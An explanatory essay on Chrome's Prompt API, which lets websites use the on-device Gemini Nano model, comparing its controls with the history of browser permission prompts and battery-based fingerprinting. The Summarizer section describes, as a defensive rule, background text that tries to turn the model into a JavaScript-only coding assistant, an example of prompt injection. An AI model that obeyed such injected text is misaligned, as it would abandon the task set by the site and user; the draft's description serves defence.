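# What the history of browser permissions teaches about language models that websites can use

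## How does a web page reach a language model in the browser, and what controls apply?

A web browser downloads pages and runs the code they contain. Browser makers have steadily expanded what this code can do, and pages can now request the visitor's location, send notifications, use the camera and run calculations on the graphics processor. Since May 2026, pages in Google's Chrome browser have also been able to use a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The model is stored on the visitor's own computer, and an ordinary website can send it a written request (a prompt) and read the reply.

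Google calls the interface between page and model the Prompt API. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program offers to another. The model is Gemini Nano, which is called a built-in model because Chrome supplies and runs it. In *Intent to Ship*, Bogadi (2026) asked Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, to approve the feature's release. Bogadi mainly argued that one model for all sites saves the user's bandwidth and disk space, and that developers can use it with little preparation. The intended uses include captioning images, transcribing audio and extracting facts from documents. *Using the Prompt API*, from MDN's widely used reference for web developers, adds that sensitive data can stay on the device and that the model works offline.

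Visitors do not choose the code in the pages they open, and some of it may come from advertisers or other third parties. Sites have abused earlier browser features, and browser makers have responded by restricting or removing those features. Only some of these restrictions apply to the Prompt API.

### The rules browsers already had

Browsers identify a website by its **origin**, the combination of scheme, host and port. A page served over https from recipes.example on port 443 has a different origin from a page served from shop.recipes.example, even if the same company runs both. The **same-origin policy** limits how a page can interact with other origins. For example, code on the recipe site cannot read the messages in a webmail page that the visitor has open in another tab. The policy restricts reading more than sending, so a page can often make the browser send a request to another origin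 without being able to read the response.

A **secure context** is a page delivered in a way the browser trusts, which in practice means over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's transfer protocol, HTTP. The operator of a café's Wi-Fi could insert code into a page sent over plain HTTP, so browsers don't let such pages use the camera. HTTPS shows which site sent the page and that nobody altered it on the way. A fraudulent site can use HTTPS too, so HTTPS doesn't guarantee that the sender is honest.

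**User activation** means that the visitor has clicked, tapped or pressed a key on the page. Most browsers let a page open a pop-up window in response to a click but block a pop-up that appears by itself. There are two kinds of activation, and the difference matters for the Prompt API. Transient activation expires shortly after the interaction, and some features use it up. Sticky activation lasts as long as the page stays open.

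A **permission prompt** lets the user decide whether to grant access. For example, when a map site requests the visitor's location, the browser shows a box with options to allow or block the request.

A page can also contain a **cross-origin iframe**, which is an embedded page from another origin, such as an advertisement in a news article. The outer page can use **Permissions Policy** to set which features it and its frames may use. For example, a news site can deny camera access to every advertisement it embeds.

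### Checking for a model

Suppose the owner of recipes.example wants a button that shortens long recipes. The page also carries an advertisement from ads.example in an iframe. The site's code starts by calling availability(), and with the call it states which languages it expects and whether it will send text, images or audio. (The replies are always text.) Google (2024) lists four possible answers:

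- "unavailable": the device, or the combination of options, has no support, perhaps for want of disk space.
- "downloadable": the feature would work after a download that has not begun.
- "downloading": a download is under way.
- "available": the page can start at once.

Many computers cannot run the model. According to Google's developer guide, *The Prompt API* (2025), the computer must run Windows 10 or 11, macOS 13 or later, Linux, or ChromeOS on a Chromebook Plus, Google's brand for better-equipped laptops. Phones do not qualify. The disk volume that holds the user's Chrome profile needs at least 22 GB free. The computer also needs either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory, or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. Audio input works only with the graphics processor. The internet connection must be unmetered. Mehrotra (2026), in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s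 AI documentation with important answers to on-device AI*, reported that Google's help page for ordinary users gives a slightly lower disk figure of 20 GB. The model itself takes up much less space. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, put it at 4.27 GB.

The draft specification of the Prompt API already sets several controls at this stage. The draft is published by the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which works under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. The object that contains all the API's commands exists only in secure contexts, so code on a page loaded over plain HTTP cannot use them.

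The advertisement in the iframe, which comes from ads.example, cannot use the model by default. The draft ties the Prompt API to a Permissions Policy entry named "language-model", which by default allows only the page the visitor opened and frames from the same origin. In a blocked frame, availability() returns "unavailable" and the other commands fail with an error, according to MDN's *Permissions-Policy*. The recipe site can delegate access by adding an attribute to the iframe. It can also send the page with a header listing the permitted origins, and an advertiser missing from that list stays blocked even if the iframe has the attribute.

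The site, not the visitor, controls this restriction. It protects the recipe site, and the people who trust it, from frames that neither of them controls. It does not restrict the recipe site itself or outside code that the owner pastes directly into the page, as many sites do with analytics and advertising scripts. That code runs under the site's own origin, so it has the same access as the owner's code.

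Web workers, scripts that run in the background alongside a page, cannot use the Prompt API. Google attributes this to the complexity of establishing which page is responsible for each worker, which a browser would have to do before checking the Permissions Policy, rather than to concern about hidden use. Google writes in its guide that workers lack access "for now", so the exclusion may not be a lasting protection.

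A page can get an answer from availability() without a click or a permission prompt. The answer is a small fact about the visitor's computer, which a site could combine with others to recognise the device. The draft rules therefore suggest that a browser disguise the answer where necessary, returning "downloadable" even when the model is already downloaded.

### Starting a session

Next the code calls create(), which prepares the model and returns a session. The draft specification of the Prompt API takes the procedure for this from *Writing Assistance APIs*, a related draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group that covers tools for summarising and rewriting text. That draft is not a W3C standard or on the formal track to become one, but it remains the fullest statement of how the feature should behave.

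In outline, when a page calls create(), the browser checks the Permissions Policy again and refuses if the page lacks access. It then looks up the model's state. If the model is unavailable, create() fails. If the model is available, the browser loads it and gives the page a session, with no further test. The browser checks for user activation only if the model still needs downloading, and create() then fails if the visitor has not interacted with the page.

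At that point the browser "may display a user interface to the user to confirm" the download, or it may refuse the download because of other signs that the user would not want it. In a specification, "may" makes a step optional, so each browser maker decides whether to ask. Any such prompt would be about the download, and the procedure includes no step for asking whether this particular site may use the model.

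During a download, the browser reports progress to the page as a fraction of the whole, so that the page does not learn the exact size of the file. The page can abandon its request, but the browser should keep what it has fetched and should not cancel the download, because a site that could start and stop downloads at will could use the changing state of the model to help identify visitors. Visitors may find it odd that they can click one button on a site, leave, and still end up with several gigabytes of model on disk.

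Sources disagree on whether the visitor must interact with the page before every session or only before a download. According to MDN, create() and the other methods require transient activation, as a precaution against apps that use the model without user interaction. MDN's *LanguageModel*, the reference entry for the command, and *Prompt API*, the overview of the feature, make the same claim for create(). If this were right, a page could not start a session unless the visitor had recently interacted with it.

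Chrome requires the user to interact with the page only if the model has not finished downloading. Google states this requirement for when availability() returns "downloadable" or "downloading", and gives none for when the model is ready. The draft procedure likewise has no check in its branch for an available model. In web-platform-tests (WPT), the suite that browser makers share to compare their products, *Language Model Create User Activation* first checks that create() fails without interaction when a download is necessary. It then simulates a click, lets the model become available, uses up the click, and checks that create() still succeeds. *Summarizer requires a user gesture* (Camden, 2025) reports an error message stating that Chrome requires a gesture "when availability is 'downloading' or 'downloadable'".

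It is a little less clear how recent the interaction must be. In WPT's *LanguageModel.create() User Activation Tests*, any earlier interaction with the page, however old, is enough to allow the download, but Google recommends that developers check a browser property that reports only recent interaction. Camden's page failed even though its author had earlier dropped a file onto it and kept interacting with it. This suggests that Chrome required more recent interaction at the time, although another participant in the discussion could not reproduce the failure. In another small mismatch, Chrome applies the test while a download is in progress, whereas the draft applies it only before a download begins.

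A page needs the visitor to click only when the model has to be downloaded. If the computer already has the model, a page can create a session while loading, before the visitor interacts with the page.

All sites share one copy of the model, so once one site has triggered the download, the others don't need a click. Google's *Writer API*, a guide to one of the related tools, notes that anyone who has already used a built-in API will usually have the model. TrendAI reports that Chrome also installs it on qualifying desktops without asking, a practice that is itself disputed. The user activation requirement therefore applies less often as more people get the model. Once the model is installed, according to TrendAI, any HTTPS site can run it "with no consent prompt, no usage indicator, and no rate limit".

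### Prompting the model

A session is one conversation with the model. The recipe site passes the recipe to prompt(), with an instruction to shorten it, and gets the whole reply at once. A variant of prompt() delivers the reply piece by piece. Earlier exchanges stay in the session and influence later ones. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, Chrome discards the oldest exchanges first but always keeps the system prompt, the opening instruction that sets the model's general behaviour.

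Each message in a session is labelled "system", "user" or "assistant". These names come from chatbots, where a company writes the system prompt, a person types the user's messages and the model produces the assistant's. In the Prompt API, the page's code can write all three kinds. A "user" message need not come from the visitor, who may not know that a conversation is going on. The page can insert replies that the model never gave. It can also write the first words of the next reply for the model to continue, which Google presents as a way to obtain a particular format. The page therefore has close to full control over what the model receives.

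A site has little control over which model it uses. When a Microsoft developer objected that sites could not specify a version, Reilly Grant of the Chrome team replied, in the discussion below Bogadi's request, "The browser picks the model." Grant reasoned that if sites could choose, each would download its own model, which the feature is meant to prevent. The model can therefore change while a site's code stays the same. Chrome moved from the second version of Gemini Nano to the third during the public trial, and Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* lets its members test another Google model, Gemma 4, through the same commands. A safety property measured in one version of the built-in model may not hold after the next update.

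When a page calls prompt(), the Permissions Policy still applies, but no new control is added. The visitor sees no permission request and no sign that the model is running. Under the draft rules, browsers should ensure that one page does not overly interfere with another, for example by calling the model in a tight loop from a background tab. The rules suggest queues, rate limits and less favourable treatment for pages the user is not looking at, but do not require any of these measures.

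When the recipe site has finished, it can call destroy(), which stops any work in progress and frees the memory. Google encourages sites to do this, but they may keep the session open instead. If the visitor reloads the page, the browser does not restore the conversation, but the site can store a copy itself and load it into a new session.

### Release dates and the administrator's switches

Google released the Prompt API in stages. Chrome extensions got it first, with Chrome 138 in June 2025. Websites followed with Chrome 139 in August 2025, but only in an origin trial, a time-limited test in which registered websites may use a feature before its general release. The trial continued until Google opened the API to all websites with Chrome 148 in May 2026. Extensions can also adjust how varied the model's replies are, but Google was still testing those settings for websites at the time of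 the general release.

The step from extensions to websites was bigger than it looks from the version numbers, because people choose which extensions to install and can remove them, whereas following a link is enough to run a website's code. Among other browser makers, Mozilla opposed the step, and Microsoft's Edge team announced in May 2026 that it would keep the interface off for the time being.

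Bogadi describes two policies that let organisations turn the feature off in the employee browsers they manage. GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings disables the model download, so the Prompt API has nothing to run. BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled blocks websites and extensions from the built-in interfaces, but Chrome's own features can still use an on-device model. The second is the more interesting design because it separates the browser's use of the model from use by websites and extensions. Both are all-or-nothing settings for administrators, and neither lets a person allow one site and refuse another.

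### What Google says the model has no access to

People may suspect that websites can ask a language model about their documents and browsing history, since the model is stored on the same disk. Google addressed this in May 2025, when it submitted the proposal to the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features. In the request, preserved in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), Google states that the model is not trained on data about the individual user and cannot access such data. Google adds that it repeats this disclaimer in as many places as possible because people sometimes seem confused about it.

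The draft rules likewise forbid browsers from training the model on what users enter or storing that input in any way the model could access later. Without such a rule, something a visitor typed on a medical site might resurface in a reply to a shopping site, bypassing the same-origin policy.

In its August 2025 review, the TAG objected that the proposal did not explain how anyone would enforce this. Domenic Denicola, then an editor of the draft at Google, answered that enforcement is simple because a browser maker only has to avoid feeding the data in. Denicola also pointed out several errors in the review, including quotations that did not exist in the proposal, and the TAG withdrew it the next day. Denicola seems to be right on the narrow question, since prompting a model does not change its files and a browser has to do extra work to make one session's text available in another. The TAG's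 members were thinking of a different case, in which the browser sends the prompt to a model belonging to the operating system or to an outside service with its own data practices. The draft permits both arrangements. Google's assurance covers Gemini Nano in Chrome, not every browser that might adopt the interface.

The model has no access to the visitor's files, but the page can put any information it already has into a prompt, such as what the visitor typed, a photograph they uploaded, or the articles they read on that site. The assurance is only that the model won't give the page information from elsewhere on the computer. It doesn't cover a page that uses the model to analyse data the page collected itself, which is one of the purposes for which Google offers the feature.

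### Narrower interfaces to the same model

The Prompt API accepts any request in words. Chrome also has interfaces that each perform one task. The Summarizer shortens text, the Writer drafts new text in a chosen tone, the Rewriter revises existing text and the Proofreader corrects it. These four use the same kind of general language model as the Prompt API and handle text only. The Translator and the Language Detector use smaller specialist models. Google says some of these single-task interfaces are in the ordinary release of Chrome and others are still in trials.

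A page that uses the Summarizer can choose the summary's type (a brief overview, a teaser, a list of key points or a headline), its length (short, medium or long) and its format (plain text or simple formatting). Under the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, a short headline should have no more than 12 words and a short list of key points no more than three items. A page may also supply background to help with the summary, but a browser does not conform to the draft if it treats the background as instructions and lets it draw the model away from summarising. If the text to summarise is "What is the capital of France?", the right output is something like "A question about France", not "Paris". The browser should also ignore background that describes the model as a coding assistant that must answer only in JavaScript. This counts in the draft as attempted prompt injection, meaning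 text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions.

The Summarizer is meant to prevent a page from redirecting the model to some other task, which the Prompt API does not attempt. Browsers may not fully achieve this. The draft says implementers should do their utmost, but it concedes that language models may not even keep to a word count.

The Summarizer follows the same procedure at create(), works only over HTTPS and is not available in web workers. The Translator is somewhat stricter about clicks. Chromium's *Translator* code change makes it use up the user's activation when it has to download something, so that one click does not authorize several downloads.

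In November 2026 Chrome was also testing the Decisions API. Dobler (2026), in *Chrome testet die Decisions API für lokale Entscheidungsmodelle*, describes it as a local model that chooses among options without using the cloud. A page can already get something similar from the Prompt API by attaching a schema, a formal description of the permitted answers. In one of Google's examples, the model must answer true or false when asked whether a post is about pottery. A dedicated interface would build in this restriction, which each developer must currently remember to add.

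These restrictions help a well-meaning developer who wants predictable behaviour, but they would restrain a hostile page only in a browser that offered the task interfaces without the Prompt API. Where both are available, the page can use the less restricted Prompt API to reach the same model, under the same controls and with no additional question to the user.

### Two routes that bypass the built-in model

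A page can also bring its own model. It downloads the files like any other data and runs them with general-purpose browser technology: WebAssembly, which runs compiled code nearly as fast as an ordinary program; WebGPU, which lets pages use the graphics processor; or WebNN, an interface designed for neural networks. The developer then knows exactly which model is running, but the download is large and other sites cannot share it. Microsoft's *Writing Assistance APIs*, the documentation for Edge's version of the task interfaces, lists as an advantage of the browser's built-in model that it is downloaded once and shared between sites. The "language-model" entry in Permissions Policy does not apply to a model the page brings, because the browser treats running it as ordinary computation.

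The remaining route is to a model outside the browser. Some people run a local model server, a separate program such as Ollama that keeps a model on the computer and answers requests sent to a local network address. A web page may try to send requests to this server. The browser's rules on network traffic and any checks the server makes can block them.

Like the Prompt API, neither route involves a permission prompt that mentions a language model. Under the proposed *Web Models API*, by contrast, a page would name the specific open-weight model it wants (one whose files anyone may download), and the browser would ask the user before granting access. Sites would still share a single copy of the files, but each site would need separate permission for each model, and the user could view and revoke these permissions.

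## Do permission prompts protect people, and would one work for a language model?

Browsers imposed the first restrictions on web pages without asking users for permission. Early on, a page could open any number of pop-up windows, and sites abused this. According to *Reexamining Consent* (2018), a position paper from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, unrestricted pop-ups could quickly make a computer unusable. Browsers responded by generally allowing one new window for each click or key press. Visitors don't have to make any judgement under this rule, and they can easily see and close a window they didn't want.

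Browsers at first let any page play audio, but they marked noisy pages with an indicator and let users mute them. Mozilla describes this as asking for forgiveness. It didn't work well enough, so browsers went on to restrict playback itself, particularly while a page is loading. A mute button is little help once a laptop has started playing an advertisement in a library.

Browsers mostly reserve this kind of implied permission for access that ends soon or that the user can easily take back. Location is different because a site can keep the coordinates it receives. Geolocation was one of the first features, perhaps the first, to have a permission prompt. Martin Thomson and Marcos Caceres, who wrote the Mozilla paper, thought it might be the best example of a prompt working as intended. People understand what they are giving away, they can usually ignore the question on a desktop computer and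 carry on reading, and they can revoke access later. But people accepted location requests much less often than other requests. Thomson and Caceres attributed this partly to sites that ask as soon as the page opens, before the visitor has any reason to agree.

### How sites misused notifications

Notifications are short messages that a site can display on the user's screen even when the site is closed. They suit calendars and chat services, and Chrome has supported them since 2015. They also give any site an easy way to bring visitors back, so many sites began asking for permission to send them.

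The Chromium Blog's *Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (2020) distinguishes abusive permission requests from abusive messages. Some sites withheld their content until the visitor clicked "Allow". Once a site had permission, it could send messages that promoted malware or tricked people into giving up private information.

Firefox users rarely wanted the notifications that sites offered. In the month to 24 January 2019, the test version Firefox Beta showed about 18 million notification prompts. Users accepted fewer than 3% of them, and almost 19% of the prompts made users leave the site immediately, according to Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox*. The same users accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone. The acceptance rate for notifications was even lower in the ordinary release of Firefox, where Mozilla counted 1.45 billion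 prompts in a single month. Users accepted 23.66 million of these, or about 1.6%, and clicked "Not Now" on roughly 500 million.

Asking again after someone clicked "Not Now" rarely worked, since about 85% of acceptances came from people who had never clicked it. Firefox 70 therefore replaced that button with "Never". From version 72, Firefox showed the full prompt only after the visitor interacted with the page, such as by clicking. For other requests, it showed a small icon in the address bar that the visitor could click to see the prompt.

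In Mozilla's tests, people accepted far more of the prompts that followed an interaction. When the test version, Firefox Nightly, required an interaction before a prompt, users allowed 52% of first-time requests. In the ordinary release, new users accepted 56% of such requests and existing users 24%. Some of the difference is probably because sites that wait for a click often have their own button for turning on alerts, and people who press it have already decided they want them. The requirement spares everyone else a pointless question, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that a click helps people understand what they are agreeing to.

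### Quieter prompts and automatic revocation

Chrome had the same problem on a larger scale. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, examined more than 800 million responses to notification prompts from over 300 million copies of the browser. Users granted 10% of the requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. The Android prompt covered the page until the user answered, which may explain some of the difference.

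The team, all Google employees, designed a quieter prompt, a crossed-out bell that showed the browser had blocked notifications and let users reverse this. In a first trial, some users of a test version saw only quiet designs. Grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Only the prominence of the request had changed, so many ordinary acceptances seem to depend on a prompt that is hard to overlook.

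Chrome therefore used the quiet prompt selectively. The Chromium Blog announced in January 2020 that it would appear automatically for people who usually refuse and on sites where very few people accept. Bilogrevic and colleagues tested this version for ten days on more than 40 million copies of the browser, half of which kept the old prompt. On Android, the average refusal rate fell from 56.1% to 38.5%, while the acceptance rate fell only slightly, from 20.1% to 19.1%. The share of prompts that people ignored rose from 4% to 20%. On desktop, where people could already ignore the old prompt, refusals fell from 14.5% to 11.5%.

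Chrome later replaced the rule about individual users with a small machine-learning model that runs on the user's device and predicts whether they will refuse a request. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Interrupt Me*, report that users granted only about 1% of the requests the model quietened. That figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because people can't easily grant a request they haven't seen. In the team's survey of 13,109 desktop users, 51% had not noticed the quiet prompt, and only 40% of those asked how to override it chose an action that would have helped. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request after all. Harbach and colleagues suspect that people's stated intentions differ from their behaviour, which is plausible, but some may not have known where to click. Most respondents still liked the intervention, and 84% called it at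 least moderately helpful.

Better prompts don't affect permissions that people have already given. In December 2022 the Chrome team revoked permissions that people had granted, without adequate warning, to the 30 most disruptive sites on desktop and the 30 most disruptive on mobile. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications. Since October 2025 Chrome has routinely withdrawn permission from sites that send many notifications and get little response. It tells the user, who can restore the permission, and it exempts web apps that the user has installed. In Google's tests, total clicks on notifications hardly changed, which suggests that people lost few notifications they wanted.

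By August 2026 Google was also revoking permissions from networks of sites that coordinate abusive messages, and limiting disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) say in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* that Google's measures had cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in that year alone, but they give no total for comparison. Still, abuse on that scale had got past the prompt, and to intervene, Google needed to know which sites had permission and how they were using it.

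### What people do when a prompt appears

Acceptance rates don't show why people click. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, tried to find out by combining usage data with questionnaires. The usage data came from more than 100 million desktop copies of Chrome over the 28 days ending on 30 June 2023. Two short questionnaires, which appeared about five seconds after a person had dealt with a real prompt, produced 25,706 usable responses.

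Across the four most common features, people ignored 42.7% of prompts, dismissed 33.9% with the "x" button, allowed 14.6% and explicitly denied 8.8%. The rates differed sharply between features, and sometimes also according to whether the person had clicked or typed on the page in the previous five seconds:

| Feature requested | Allowed without recent interaction | Allowed after recent interaction |
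|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% |

About 84% of these prompts appeared without the user having recently interacted with the page, so most sites were still choosing when to ask. Harbach suggests that people accept camera and microphone requests because they benefit immediately, for example by being seen in a video call.

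The questionnaire answers suggest that people decide fairly sensibly. Among those who allowed access, 73.1% chose at least one reason that Harbach classed as rational, such as wanting a function that needed the feature or trusting the site. About 9% thought the site wouldn't work otherwise, and 6% wanted the prompt to go away. People who had just interacted with the page were no more likely to give a rational reason than people who hadn't, which supports the suspicion that a click is weak evidence of understanding.

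These answers have two limitations. Fewer than 2% of the people invited answered any questions, and those most irritated by prompts may have been the least willing to answer a survey. Trust in the site also counted as a rational reason, whether or not the site deserved it, so someone who trusted a fraudulent site would have been counted as deciding rationally. Harbach measured how people decide, but neither this study nor the notification experiments measured how much harm the prompts prevented.

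### What consent requires

Thomson and Caceres set a stricter standard, based on three conditions for informed consent from the Belmont Report, a guide to the ethics of research on human subjects. Information means the person is told everything about what they are agreeing to, comprehension means they understand it, and voluntariness means they are competent to decide and free from coercion. For the web they added accountability, which requires that people can see when a site uses its access and can revoke it.

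Even when a feature is familiar, people may not know enough about its risks to make an informed decision. Most people understand that a microphone records speech, but few would guess that it can pick up ultrasound, which machines in the same room can use to pass messages covertly, or that the noise of a computer's fans may reveal how hard it is working. Outside researchers discovered some such risks only after browsers had released the features. Thomson and Caceres argue that if browser makers find the consequences hard to foresee, it may be unreasonable to expect non-experts to weigh them.

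They also object to relying on prompts on moral grounds. They call it irresponsible to use consent for "offloading responsibility for the safety of features", because a browser maker that releases a risky feature behind a prompt moves the decision to someone with less knowledge. They want browser makers to limit the damage from a wrong answer and to make that damage visible and reversible wherever possible, but not to abolish prompts.

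### The argument over Idle Detection

This disagreement became public in October 2020 over the Idle Detection API, a proposed interface that would let a website detect whether the user was active at the device. A chat service could use it, for example, to send alerts only to the device its user was using. Reilly Grant of the Chrome team asked the developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, for their official position. They had already declined the feature because of fingerprinting (recognising a device by combining small facts about it), but Grant pointed out that the proposal now required the user's permission.

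In the mailing-list thread *Request for a position on the Idle Detection API*, Fraser (2020), an engineer at Apple, replied by asking what kind of prompt would let the user make an informed decision. Grant (2020) referred Fraser to screenshots of Chromium's existing prompt.

Niwa (2020), also writing for WebKit, said users would have to consider that a site that knew they were away could choose that moment to mine cryptocurrency or launch an attack. Grant answered that sites could already make a good guess from inactivity on the page, and that limiting background work was a better defence against mining. Grant also thought it was the site's job to explain the request convincingly. Niwa rejected this because users would then be judging the danger from "a text which is supplied by malicious content".

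Later research gives Niwa some support. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,600 different explanations that sites display around permission requests with Chrome's usage data. Acceptance rates were higher when sites gave an explanation, whatever its tone. A positive tone was associated with an 18% increase, and an overlay, a layer that the site draws over its page before or alongside the prompt, with a 41% increase. The study did not assign explanations at random, so the difference may arise because better sites explain their requests more often. But if overlays do raise acceptance rates, dishonest sites can use them too.

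The permission requirement didn't satisfy other critics either. In 2021 Tantek, commenting on the proposal in Mozilla's public forum on web standards, warned that a site could keep long-term records of when someone is at the computer, work out their daily routine, such as when they have lunch, and use it to manipulate them. A prompt that mentions only whether the user is "active" would be unlikely to make them think of this risk.

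### Drafting the question for a language model

Fraser's question also applies to the built-in model. The shortest honest prompt would be something like "recipes.example wants to use the AI model on this device", with buttons to allow or block, which gives the visitor almost no basis for a decision. Location and camera prompts can be just as short because people can tell from the feature's name most of what the site will receive. In a May 2025 discussion recorded by W3C TAG, a participant identified as Martin noted that a site could use the Prompt API for anything one might want from a language model. The browser therefore can't include the site's purpose in the prompt unless the site supplies it, and the site could lie.

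A fuller version might read:

> Allow recipes.example to run a language model on this computer? The site will write the instructions and receive the replies. It can use the model to examine anything you type, upload or read here. Running the model may slow your computer and drain its battery. The replies may be wrong, and text from other people may influence them.

This is 56 words long, and it still omits the possible download of several gigabytes and what the site might learn about the device. Few people looking for a recipe would read it.

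People who read the prompt might well misunderstand it. They could wrongly conclude from the words "on this computer" that the model knows their personal data, and refuse because they fear for files that the model cannot open. Adding that the model runs locally might reassure them too much, since the page receives the model's replies and can send them to the site's own server.

Blocking a built-in model also protects people less than blocking a camera, which keeps pictures from the site. Recipes.example already has the text it would give the built-in model, and it can send that text to a model on its own servers without asking the browser's permission. Blocking the local model could therefore even be worse for privacy. It does stop the site from using the visitor's processor and battery to run this model, although the page could still download a smaller model of its own.

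Making sure that visitors consent freely would be no easier for a language model than it was for notifications. A site could withhold its articles until the visitor allowed the model, and the visitor would have little way of telling whether the page needed it.

The Prompt API currently gives visitors very little means of holding sites accountable. Nothing shows them that a page is using the model, and no setting lets them revoke one site's access. Thomson and Caceres noted a similar gap in 2018, writing that heavy processor use is hard to trace to a particular site. Browser makers could fix much of this without adding a prompt.

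### The case for asking anyway

Informed consent may be too strict a standard, because a prompt can protect someone who doesn't understand it. The site has no access until the user agrees. W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a draft standard for features that need the user's express permission, treats an unanswered request like a refusal. In the month that Mozilla examined, more than 1.4 billion notification prompts ended without the site getting access. Many of those users were probably paying no attention, but they still didn't receive the notifications.

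A prompt also makes hidden activity visible. Voss contrasts the Prompt API with the camera and microphone, where a page has to trigger a prompt before it can start recording. If the model required one too, a page couldn't use it in the background without first alerting the user, who might be suspicious of a recipe site that asked for a language model before showing any recipes. Some people would miss the prompt (30% of Harbach's respondents who had ignored a prompt said they hadn't noticed it), but access would stay off for them.

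Refusals are useful to browser makers as well. Chrome drew up its list of intrusive sites from millions of individual decisions, and it can revoke permissions automatically only because each site has its own. The built-in model has no record of refusals and no per-site permissions, so if a site began to misuse it, Chrome could not detect the misuse from a refusal rate or stop it by revoking a permission.

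The burden on users would depend on how often sites asked. Desktop Chrome showed about four prompts per thousand page loads for the four features in Harbach's study. If shops, newspapers and forums all started using the model for small tasks, that number could rise considerably, and people would learn to dismiss the prompt as they did with notifications. They might accept a request more often if it followed a click on "Shorten this recipe", since the benefit would be as immediate as in a video call. Harbach warns against extending the results to newer features, so this is only a guess.

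On this evidence, a prompt would be a reasonable way to make it harder for websites to use the model without the visitor's knowledge. But a click on "Allow" would be poor evidence that the visitor had accepted the risks, and a browser maker could not fairly use it as a defense if something went wrong.

### Permission for one site and one model

The Web Models API proposal of 2026 is built around a permission prompt. A page calls requestAccess() with the identifier of the model it wants, and the first request must begin with a user gesture such as a click. If the user refuses, the page can't use that model, and the browser doesn't silently substitute another. The browser also monitors the model's resource use while it runs.

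Each identifier refers to one release, with fixed files and default settings, and any change to these requires a new identifier. Users grant access separately for each model, so a site that moved to a new release would presumably have to ask for permission again. Under the Prompt API, by contrast, the model can change without anyone's permission. The proposal leaves open who would maintain a shared catalogue of models and how browsers would retire old ones.

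Separate permissions for each model help developers more than visitors, because a developer can test a particular release and rely on its behaviour. Most visitors have no basis for choosing between model identifiers, so they could face more prompts without making better decisions. The design meets Mozilla's accountability condition through its list of permissions, which users can inspect and revoke. That list would work just as well with one permission per site.

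### Indicators, expiring permissions and browser-drawn buttons

Browsers also have ways to keep users in control without asking them another question. Usage indicators, such as the icon on a tab that is playing sound, show when a site is using a feature. If a laptop suddenly became noisy because a site was running a language model, an indicator could at least show the user which tab was responsible. The history of audio in browsers suggests that an indicator alone would not be enough.

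Permissions can also expire. When Harbach compared browsers in 2023, Safari remembered a decision about location for at most one day, and Firefox offered a one-time option. Chrome removes camera and location permissions from sites that the user has stopped visiting. The W3C draft says that the specification of each feature that needs permission should suggest a suitable lifetime. Expiry limits the damage from a careless "Allow", though with short lifetimes browsers have to ask users more often.

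Normally a page draws its own button for requesting location and the site's code triggers the permission prompt, so the browser can't be sure what the visitor wanted. Chrome's newer geolocation element is a button that the site places in its page but the browser controls. Google first tested a more general version that also covered the camera and microphone. According to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element*, Zoom recorded 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors in that trial, and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it saw a 20% increase in successful location requests. On the property site ZapImóveis, 54.4% of users who had previously blocked access restored it when they saw the button. These figures all measure how easily people granted access, so they don't show whether the button helped anyone refuse a request they should have refused.

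A browser-drawn button could suit the Summarizer, one of Chrome's single-task interfaces. The browser could label the button "Summarise this page", and a click would clearly show that the user wanted a summary. The Prompt API is open-ended, so the browser would have no specific task to put on the label.

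## What did browsers do about features that revealed facts about the device?

Browsers ask the user before a page can use the camera, but they let any page read many smaller facts about the device, such as its screen size, fonts and browser version. Few of these facts are sensitive, but tracking companies combine them into a fingerprint, and an unusual enough fingerprint identifies a device even after its owner has deleted all cookies. Before letting pages read another fact, browser makers have to judge how much it would add to the fingerprint, and they misjudged this for information about the battery.

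### Why any page could read the battery

The Battery Status API told a page how full the device's battery was, whether it was charging, and how many seconds remained until it would be full or empty. The designers had sensible uses in mind, such as letting a web word processor save documents more often when the battery was low. Their 2012 draft described a "minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting", so pages could read the battery without a permission prompt. The draft also allowed browsers to disguise the real values, so its editors must have seen some risk, but Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan (2017) point out in *Battery Status Not Included* that the editors never analysed it.

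Firefox added the feature in 2012 and Chrome in 2014. Three years after the draft, Olejnik, Acar and colleagues (2015), in *The leaking battery*, showed that the battery readings could identify devices. On most systems Firefox reported the charge to two digits, such as 0.32. On Linux it reported the operating system's figure unrounded, such as 0.9301929625425652. If a tracking company had code on two sites and saw the same long number on both at about the same time, it could conclude that the visits came from one device. Clearing cookies or switching to private browsing between the visits didn't prevent this, because neither changes the battery's charge.

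Even rounded readings were fairly distinctive when a tracker combined them. In the team's tests, the time remaining ranged from 355 to 40,277 seconds, or about 39,922 possible values. The team assumed that people plug in their laptops when the charge falls to 10%, which leaves 90 levels. Multiplying the two gives 3,592,980 combinations for a draining battery. Many of these would never occur, such as a full battery with six minutes left, but two devices would still rarely match. The readings stayed the same for only about 30 seconds, so a tracker could use them to link visits in quick succession but not visits on different days.

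Because the figure on Linux was unrounded, a site could compare several readings to work out the battery's current capacity, which the designers had never meant to reveal. Batteries lose capacity at different rates as they age, so an old battery's capacity could help to identify a laptop for much longer than half a minute.

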